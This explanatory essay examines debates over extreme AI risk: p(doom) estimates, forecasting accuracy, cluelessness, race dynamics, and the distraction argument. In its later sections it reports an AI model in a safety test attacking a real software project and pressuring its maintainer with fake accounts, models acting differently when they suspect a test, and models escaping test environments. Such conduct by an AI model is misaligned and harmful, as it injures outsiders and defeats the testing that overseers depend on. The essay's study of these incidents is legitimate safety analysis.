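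Numbers can also make officials think they understand more than they do. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

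This is a strong argument against using p(doom) alone to justify a costly ban, but it leaves out the people who would be in danger. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can demand a justification too, and "nobody can estimate the risk" would not satisfy them.

### Does not knowing mean the risk is low?

Near the end of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader pointed out in the comments that this is also a claim about the size and causes of the risk. If existential risk from AI can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted that a good policy should help if the danger is negligible, but asked why it needn't also help if the danger is great.

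*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls it unreasonable for philosophers to confidently dismiss AI risk, whether they believe that the risk is negligible or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports neither position. If it succeeds, it discredits the superforecasters' 0.38% as well as Hubinger's 10%.

Another comment on their essay raises a problem for every estimate in this section, which is that each depends on how much people are expected to do about the risk. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) of 1% could therefore come from someone who sees little danger, or from someone who sees great danger and expects people to deal with it. The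 second person's estimate would be a bad reason to cut the safety budget. In the eight-week project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

### What a number is good for

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. Hickman argues that everyone who discusses AI policy makes predictions, and that words such as "negligible" hide them. People understand such words very differently, whereas a number lets others see what the speaker expects and whether that fits the speaker's other beliefs.

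Hickman's own example shows that numerical estimates can expose mistakes that phrases like "very unlikely" and "rather more worried" would hide. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If that happened, the first would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand, and the second would raise theirs to 10.2%. But the first person's figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

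Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a repeat of the tournament might produce different figures. Hickman sees this as an advantage, because changes in a forecast show how people are reading new evidence. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate had risen to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24.

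However, the forecasters could follow reports about a particular army, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. Hickman's defence works best for the warning signs that might come before a catastrophe, and she says that identifying them is a big part of what these exercises offer policymakers. A government could agree in advance on what it would do if testers found a particular dangerous capability, whatever its members thought about p(doom).

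### Multiplying uncertain steps

Even a person with settled beliefs can have trouble expressing them as a single number. The five-step sequence at the start used one probability for each step, but hardly anyone knows those probabilities precisely.

Suppose four things must all go wrong, and someone thinks the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If these uncertainties are independent, the average for each step is 50%, and the average for the whole sequence is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the median is the case with two high steps and two low ones:

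*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081,*

or 0.8%. One low step drags the whole product down, and a high step can't pull it back up. The average is nearly eight times the median mainly because there is one chance in 16 that every step is at 90%, which would make the risk 66%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about the dangers of AI, applies this reasoning to survey answers. It asked 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic to estimate the probability of each of six steps. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently, to 97%, for there being strong incentives to build and use such systems. The essay then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

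Just over half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The simple average was about 9.6%. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, a geometric average, which gives less weight to the few very high results. The author says that a 1.6% chance of dying would make anyone think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

Picking each answer separately assumes that a person's views on one step are unrelated to their views on the next. One reader objected, giving the example of two people, one who answers 10% to all six questions and one who answers 99%. Their estimates of the total risk are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers together lowers the average to below 3%. The author responded by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. This raised the geometric average from 1.6% to 2.3% and the simple average from 9.6% to 17.3%, so shuffling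 had removed nearly half of the simple average.

Someone calculating expected deaths needs the simple average, because most of the deaths would occur in the rare high-risk cases, but the median gives a better idea of what the risk probably is. Surveys rarely specify which figure to report, so two people with identical beliefs about the four steps could answer 6% and 0.8%. The essay recommends spending more to find out whether the true risk is high or low, since a middling estimate suits neither case. A government might give up much of what AI has to offer if the risk were high, but would regret doing so if it were low.

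### The record on nearer questions

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

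Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they had not underestimated technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not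 solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other benchmarks were fairly close, though the score on a cybersecurity test was 20 points higher than expected. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though they misjudged how fast it would improve.

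### From capability to extinction

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says there are decades left to prepare. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, because that also depends on whether people could control it and how they would respond to early failures. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

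The eight-week project supports the same conclusion. Both sides already expected very powerful AI this century, and most questions about what AI would soon be able to do did little to distinguish their views. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them more. The escapes of models from test environments in summer 2026 are closer to what they asked for than any mathematics score.

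Faster progress should still raise some estimates. Someone who shared the median expert's views in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, but had expected slow progress, should now raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2% towards 10%. The benchmark results alone don't justify a higher estimate, because the 10% figure is already for a rapid scenario in which AI equals the best humans by 2030.

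Most of the questions that the sceptics and the worried group chose in 2023 will be settled in 2030, which could be too late according to some of the people Coxon described.

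## Do scenarios of extreme harm show which actions would help?

Even if everyone agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe is, they would still have to work out what to do about it. Large stakes increase the harm from an action that backfires as well as the benefit from one that works. People who start from the scale of the danger often treat the choice of action as easy, as if any serious attempt to help must be very valuable.

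Ana, in the invented case at the start, expected safety research to lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, which would save 800,000 of the people alive today on average. Suppose she learns that it is just as likely to raise the risk by one in 10,000. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, and the sales could pay for a faster race to build dangerous ones. Her expected benefit is now

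*0.5 × 800,000 − 0.5 × 800,000 = 0 lives.*

Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives changes nothing, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

If the research has a probability *q* of saving 800,000 lives and otherwise does equal harm, its expected benefit is (2*q* − 1) × 800,000 lives. This exceeds the 20,000 lives that Ben's health programme is certain to save only if *q* is above 51.25%. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, 50.000001% is enough. But at 49.999999% the research loses 200 million lives on average, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

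### Cluelessness

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that people face this kind of problem in nearly everything they do. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates it with the story of Johann Kühberger, who told his successor at Passau cathedral that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

Much smaller acts have large effects too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves describes someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of helping the old lady. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* call the consequences people can foresee "a drop in the ocean". Lenman concluded that a moral theory that judges actions by their consequences cannot guide anyone.

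Greaves rejects the claims that an action's distant effects fade and that the good and bad ones cancel out. An action that changes which child is born changes a whole life, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. Random effects also don't cancel exactly. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero. That could easily outweigh the benefit of helping one old lady.

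### Effects that cancel out and reasons that conflict

Greaves still thinks the case of the old lady is no cause for worry, because a decision depends on what someone can expect beforehand. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and nobody has more reason to believe one than the other. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't. That leaves the foreseeable benefit of helping her cross the road.

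Other choices lack this symmetry. A person may have some reasons to think an action will do good in the long run, different reasons to think it will do harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Malaria nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventors. There is evidence for each of these effects, and none has an equally likely opposite that cancels it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

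On her account, AI safety research is more like the malaria nets case than the old lady case. It could speed up dangerous development by making AI easier to sell, and it could teach people how to control AI. These are different mechanisms, and Ana can't assume they are equally strong just because she doesn't know which is stronger.

Mogensen argues that a person in this position may have only a range of probabilities to work with. Suppose Ana thinks the research has between a 40% and a 70% chance of helping. Its expected effect then ranges from a loss of 160,000 lives to a gain of 320,000, while the health programme would save 20,000 for certain. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers plausible, she should reject an option only if another has a better expected effect at every probability in her range. Neither option is better across the whole range, so she may choose either.

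By the same reasoning, someone who wants to do as much good as possible need not prefer a charity that supplies malaria nets to one that lets a sick child be Batman's sidekick for a day. The problem also applies to efforts to prevent extinction, including work on AI. Mogensen sees no good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aims.

### Replies to cluelessness

This argument may prove too much. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

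The maximality rule also permits someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for rain may turn down each bet in turn. Mogensen admits this drawback and is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings, but knows of no theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

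In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people can base their strategies on them. This argument works well for rescuing drowning children, which people have done many times. It helps less with superintelligence, because nobody has seen enough cases to know which patterns are good. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that borrows Lenman's title, adds that consequences still matter even if nobody can foresee them. That may be enough to defend the moral theory, but it doesn't help Ana decide where to send her money.

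The newest version of the argument, DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), goes further. He says that people have not thought of many of the ways their actions could affect the future, and that those who try to improve the future keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. He infers that nobody can justify preferring one action to another based on their total consequences, although honesty and compassion can still guide people.

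People's priorities should depend on which part of this argument they reject. DiGiovanni says that if they may ignore effects they are clueless about, they should arguably favour near-term causes, but if they must make a best guess about everything, they should look for remote and strange considerations.

In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 for a decisive answer to DiGiovanni. One commenter suggested assigning zero value to effects that nobody can assess. DiGiovanni replied that people have no reason to think the good and bad effects balance exactly, and that each new discovery should change what they expect from the effects they haven't discovered. The competition drew 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award the $50,000 prize.

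These problems most weaken arguments that count everything that will ever happen. Someone who counts only people alive today can leave out the 22nd-century dictator and the settlement of space. They still have to judge whether an action will make AI safer over the next few decades, which is hard, but no more unusual than the questions governments face about wars and pandemics. The case for safety spending based on living people is therefore less vulnerable to cluelessness than the case based on the far future, though the spending could still backfire in ordinary ways.

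### One scenario, opposite plans

Suppose the managers of an AI company believe that the first superintelligence may escape control and kill everyone. They could stop, as the Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* implies they should. Or they could try to build it first because they expect to be more careful than anyone else.

Say they think their own system would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a rival's would have a 30% chance. If they build first, the risk is 20%. If they stop, it is 30% multiplied by the chance that a rival carries on, so stopping is safer when

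*30% × chance that a rival carries on < 20%,*

which means when that chance is below two-thirds. The number of deaths would multiply both sides of this comparison, so it makes no difference to the answer. The managers need to know what their rivals would do, and whether they are really as careful as they think.

Their rivals may believe the same about themselves. If both companies hurry in order to reduce the danger, but the lost time raises the risk from either system to 40%, together they will have increased the danger.

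People who fear extreme harm also disagree about whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Publication lets outside researchers look for hidden dangers and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology, but it also lets terrorists remove the safeguards. Someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe therefore has a reason to favor publication if their worst fear is a permanent dictatorship run with AI, and a reason to favor restrictions if it is an engineered plague.

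### When a shared danger fails to slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which companies or countries don't slow down, even though they would all suffer in a catastrophe.

Two players are each ready to deploy a powerful AI. The first to do so pays a cost and, if the AI is safe, wins the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Take a prize of 100, a cost of 10, a 50% chance that the AI is safe, and a catastrophe that costs each player 1,000. The first player to deploy can expect

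*0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −460,*

and the other can expect −500. Deploying is a terrible gamble, but letting the rival do it is worse by 40. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, both results would fall by 4,500 and the gap would still be 40.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. Here they would deploy for any prize above 20, but the gamble has a positive expected value only above 1,020. With the worse catastrophe, the region extends from 20 to 10,020, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

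However, this assumes that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy. The last column of the table extends Tan's model to include the possibility that the rival also waits, in which case nobody gains or loses anything.

| Cost of the catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 20% |
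| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 92% |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 99.2% |

A larger shared danger restrains players who see some chance that the other side will hold back, but not those who are almost certain that the other side won't. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which both sides can keep to safe development if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes the situation before a race starts, whereas players already in a race assume that the others will accelerate.

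Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first then has an extra benefit equal to a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe, which is 100 in the second row of the table and 1,000 in the third. The players who most fear a disaster and most trust their own safety work therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

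Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race, since the winner's prize would be as large as before. Monitoring might calm both sides early on by showing that neither is close to winning, but near the end the slower side could learn from it that they are about to lose and respond by launching an unsafe system. Tan prefers to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize or making companies put down a large deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate.

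In the model, second place is worth almost nothing. So far it has been worth a lot, because several companies sell competing AI systems and keep overtaking one another. If the players expected to split the prize equally, neither would have a reason to deploy first. The incentive to deploy first therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence would give its first owner control over everyone else, which nobody knows.

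### What fear of AI led people to build

The leading AI companies exist partly because of this kind of reasoning. The founders of each promised a safer alternative, but each new company also added a competitor. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later launched xAI to counter what he saw as the misaligned systems of OpenAI and Google.

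They give several reasons for taking part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued, according to Tan, that the company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that releasing models gradually lets society get used to them, and that democratic countries need to stay ahead of authoritarian ones.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), claims that warnings about extinction have enriched AI companies. The warnings could have done so even if they were all sincere, because describing a technology as powerful enough to end the world also makes it sound like a good investment.

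On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

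By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Although they agree about Anthropic, they presumably disagree about what it should do instead.

The companies' defence holds only if others would have built the technology about as soon without them and their presence makes those others more careful. There is some evidence for the second condition. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable ones. But a commitment that a company can drop on its own, as Anthropic did in February, gives rivals little reason to hold back.

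### What early concern got right

The same fears also motivated funding for much of the early research on AI safety and encouraged governments to test AI themselves. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on existential risks from AI, as Thorstad notes. That year Britain also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous behaviour.

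Long before today's language models, Bostrom and others made the testable prediction that AI systems might deceive people or seek power when this served their goals. As late as November 2025, El Louadi (2025) reported in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed an AI with its own strategic awareness, and he attributed the faults of existing models to ordinary statistical and design errors. He also argued that nobody can design rules for a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

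Eight months later, the UK AI Security Institute saw behaviour much closer to the predictions. In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario described in the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

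This weakens Thorstad's argument that language models seem to understand morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He took it as a sign of this understanding that an older model, GPT-4o, refused for sensible moral reasons when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. But Mythos 5 attacked even though it could often give the right answer too.

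Thorstad's main point still stands. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. An AI's attack on a stranger's software during a test does not show that it would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

It is also hard to tell how well the response has worked. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, so they might behave worse when a scenario doesn't look like one. The original test also backfired in a small way, because it exposed an outsider to an attack.

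### Did early concern make AI safer?

Nobody can say whether decades of worry about superintelligence have made a catastrophe more or less likely. To find out, researchers would have to compare this world with one in which nobody had worried. In that world, OpenAI might not exist, and powerful language models might have arrived years later. But Google researchers invented the design those models use in 2017, so Google might have built them just as soon, with far fewer people studying how they go wrong.

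Both sides can exploit this uncertainty. A defender can say that someone else would have built powerful AI anyway, but nobody else would have done the safety research. A critic can say that the fear of AI started the race, and that companies would have had to make their products controllable in any case. Either could be right, but each needs evidence for its assumption about which would have happened anyway, the race or the safety research, and which would not.

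### When a scenario is a better guide

A scenario is a clearer guide to action if only a few steps connect the action to the outcome. Suppose someone is 80% sure of the direction of each step: that safety research makes models more reliable, that reliable models sell better, that higher sales speed up development, and so on. Each mistake reverses the predicted effect, so a second mistake cancels the first. Their chance of being right about whether the action helps is 80% with one step, 61% with three and 54% with five. If being wrong would do as much harm as being right would do good, the expected number of lives saved falls from the 800,000 that Ana hoped for to about 62,000 with five steps. With eight steps it falls to about 13,000, and Ben's health programme is the better choice.

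A scenario is also more useful if it predicts something people can check before the disaster. The theory that AI systems would deceive people gave researchers something specific to test for, and the tests could have found no deception. A scenario in which a hostile AI behaves perfectly until it takes over is much less useful. It might still be true, but no amount of good behaviour would count against it, and nobody could use it to correct a plan that was going wrong.

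People also need to be able to see the effect of their response. If Anthropic changes how it trains a model, researchers can rerun the July scenario and count the attacks, as long as they account for the model treating the scenario as a possible test. But they can't rerun the AI race without Anthropic to see whether Anthropic's presence made OpenAI more careful.

When it's unclear whether an action would help or harm, one that people can undo is safer than one they can't. A company that withholds a model this year can publish it next year, but it can never recall a model that people have downloaded. But reversibility doesn't always favour caution. A country that pauses AI development can start again later, but it may not regain its lead, and restarting won't help the people who died waiting for a cure that AI might have found.

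## Does attention to extreme AI risk come at the expense of present harms?

Work on extreme AI risk can do harm, even if it doesn't backfire, by taking time, money or public concern away from present harms. Critics have made this complaint, known as the distraction argument, since ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

### What the critics say

According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The same year, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the harm AI already does instead of on "end-of-humanity hype".

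Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a milder version of this argument in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He says people obviously should worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that panic about it will leave no room to discuss jobs, or how to get companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Someone who puts the chance of an AI apocalypse at 10% could agree with him on both points.

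The science writer Philip Ball is harsher in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but warns that claims like theirs can become a smokescreen for fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He also thinks such claims shift the blame. When an OpenAI model got out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, many reports said it had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell instead blamed the company's poor security, pointing out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards against hacking and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet.

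*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds strained power grids, water shortages and exploited workers to the list of neglected problems.

These critics disagree about how much the extreme risk matters, but they all think attention to it displaces something that would help with present harms. A test of that claim has to specify what is displaced, because the evidence is different for readers' concern, reporters' time, grants and laws.

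### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

| Supposed effect | Is it happening? | Did the talk cause it? | Does it displace other work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both |
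| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. Many academics and campaigners also take part | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives did the same while playing risks down | It could, if they block regulation |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased images made by its Gemini model "unacceptable" | Doubtful. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks to regulators | It could, but frightening people would also invite regulation |
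| Politicians write laws about future AI | Not in 2024, when California passed laws on deepfakes | No. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks | In principle |

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the four effects as proven, but parts of it are weak. ChatGPT probably caused most of the investment boom, but warnings of doom may still have added to it. The case of one embarrassed chief executive is weak evidence of how companies lobby in private.

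The evidence on displacement is the weakest part. It comes largely from a 2023 analysis by the writer Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. But interest in every aspect of AI soared after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without competition from extreme risks. It may also matter that one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks.

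They concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may greatly reduce present harms but do nothing to reduce the risk from a superintelligence.

### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence on individual readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In the first half of 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

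Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
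| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would be significant (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

If the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened, perhaps because almost anything looks small next to the end of humanity. That result just missed significance after the correction, and it disappeared in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in Study 2. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a difference between the countries could explain the change. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people more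 worried about immediate harms.

Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought both kinds of harm would be about equally significant if they happened. Reading about extinction evidently doesn't make people forget about present harms such as deepfakes.

But participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas newspaper editors have to choose what goes on the front page. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, while people in autumn 2026 saw weeks of them. And a survey of readers can't show what happens inside institutions. A legislator who worries more about fraud than superintelligence might still give the year's only AI hearing to superintelligence because famous scientists had asked to testify about it.

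### What reporters and researchers work on

Extinction has taken up a fairly small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.2% covered existential risks.

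Environmental harms appeared in 1.9% of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. The critics may be right that some present harms get little coverage, but the many articles about jobs and elections make it hard to blame coverage of extinction risk.

Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and it made a fair number of mistakes. They also counted articles regardless of how prominent each was. Another comparison, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that news coverage leans more towards tangible social harms than research papers do.

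Both studies predate Coxon's resignation, and the balance may have shifted since. Funders worried about extreme risks are also becoming more involved in journalism. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The money could fund more stories about extinction, or more of the reporting from inside ordinary companies that Mollick says is missing.

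AI researchers publish almost as many conference papers on safety as on ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. Many of the safety papers are about making ordinary systems reliable, so the number about extinction is much smaller than 2,874. However, the count leaves out papers that researchers only posted online.

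Safety and ethics together made up about 6% of the papers. A safety researcher who had chosen another subject would most likely have worked on something in the other 94%, much of which makes AI more capable. But the two fields seem to lose something by keeping apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of links between co-authors were within one field, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

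### Who gets the money?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, Humanity AI, an initiative backed by ten philanthropies, offers American community groups $10 million in total for projects on education, work and the arts, according to its *Open Call for Proposals*.

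These are only two examples, and even complete totals wouldn't show that one kind of work had taken money from the other, because that depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Coefficient Giving also pays for global health programmes, so a dollar it didn't give to Redwood might have bought malaria nets rather than helped people denied loans by a biased algorithm.

Funding may also grow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan notes that, as a result, independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on how much those companies are worth. That should concern anyone who wants outsiders to check AI systems, whether for present harms or extreme risks.

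In politics, the clearest contest has been over whether to regulate AI at all. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage regulation, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. A candidate who won because of Leading the Future's money would be unlikely to champion laws against deepfakes or discrimination.

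### What governments have done

Since the veto that Swoboda and colleagues cite, California has passed laws on both extreme AI risk and present harms. In autumn 2025 its governor signed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have safeguards for suicidal users.

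US officials addressed both extreme risks and present harms within one week in October 2026. Hashim and Irwin report that the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children. They adapted their case from an earlier one against Meta and didn't need an agreed estimate of p(doom) to bring it.

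These few examples, all from one country, show that governments can act on extreme risks and present harms at the same time. They don't show that present harms get as much attention as they otherwise would. Attorneys general and a federal task force have separate staff, but the members of a single committee have to choose what to work on first. The distraction argument is therefore most plausible for committees, and comparing how they spent their time before and after the warnings of September 2026 could test it.

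### Who decides what counts as a global priority?

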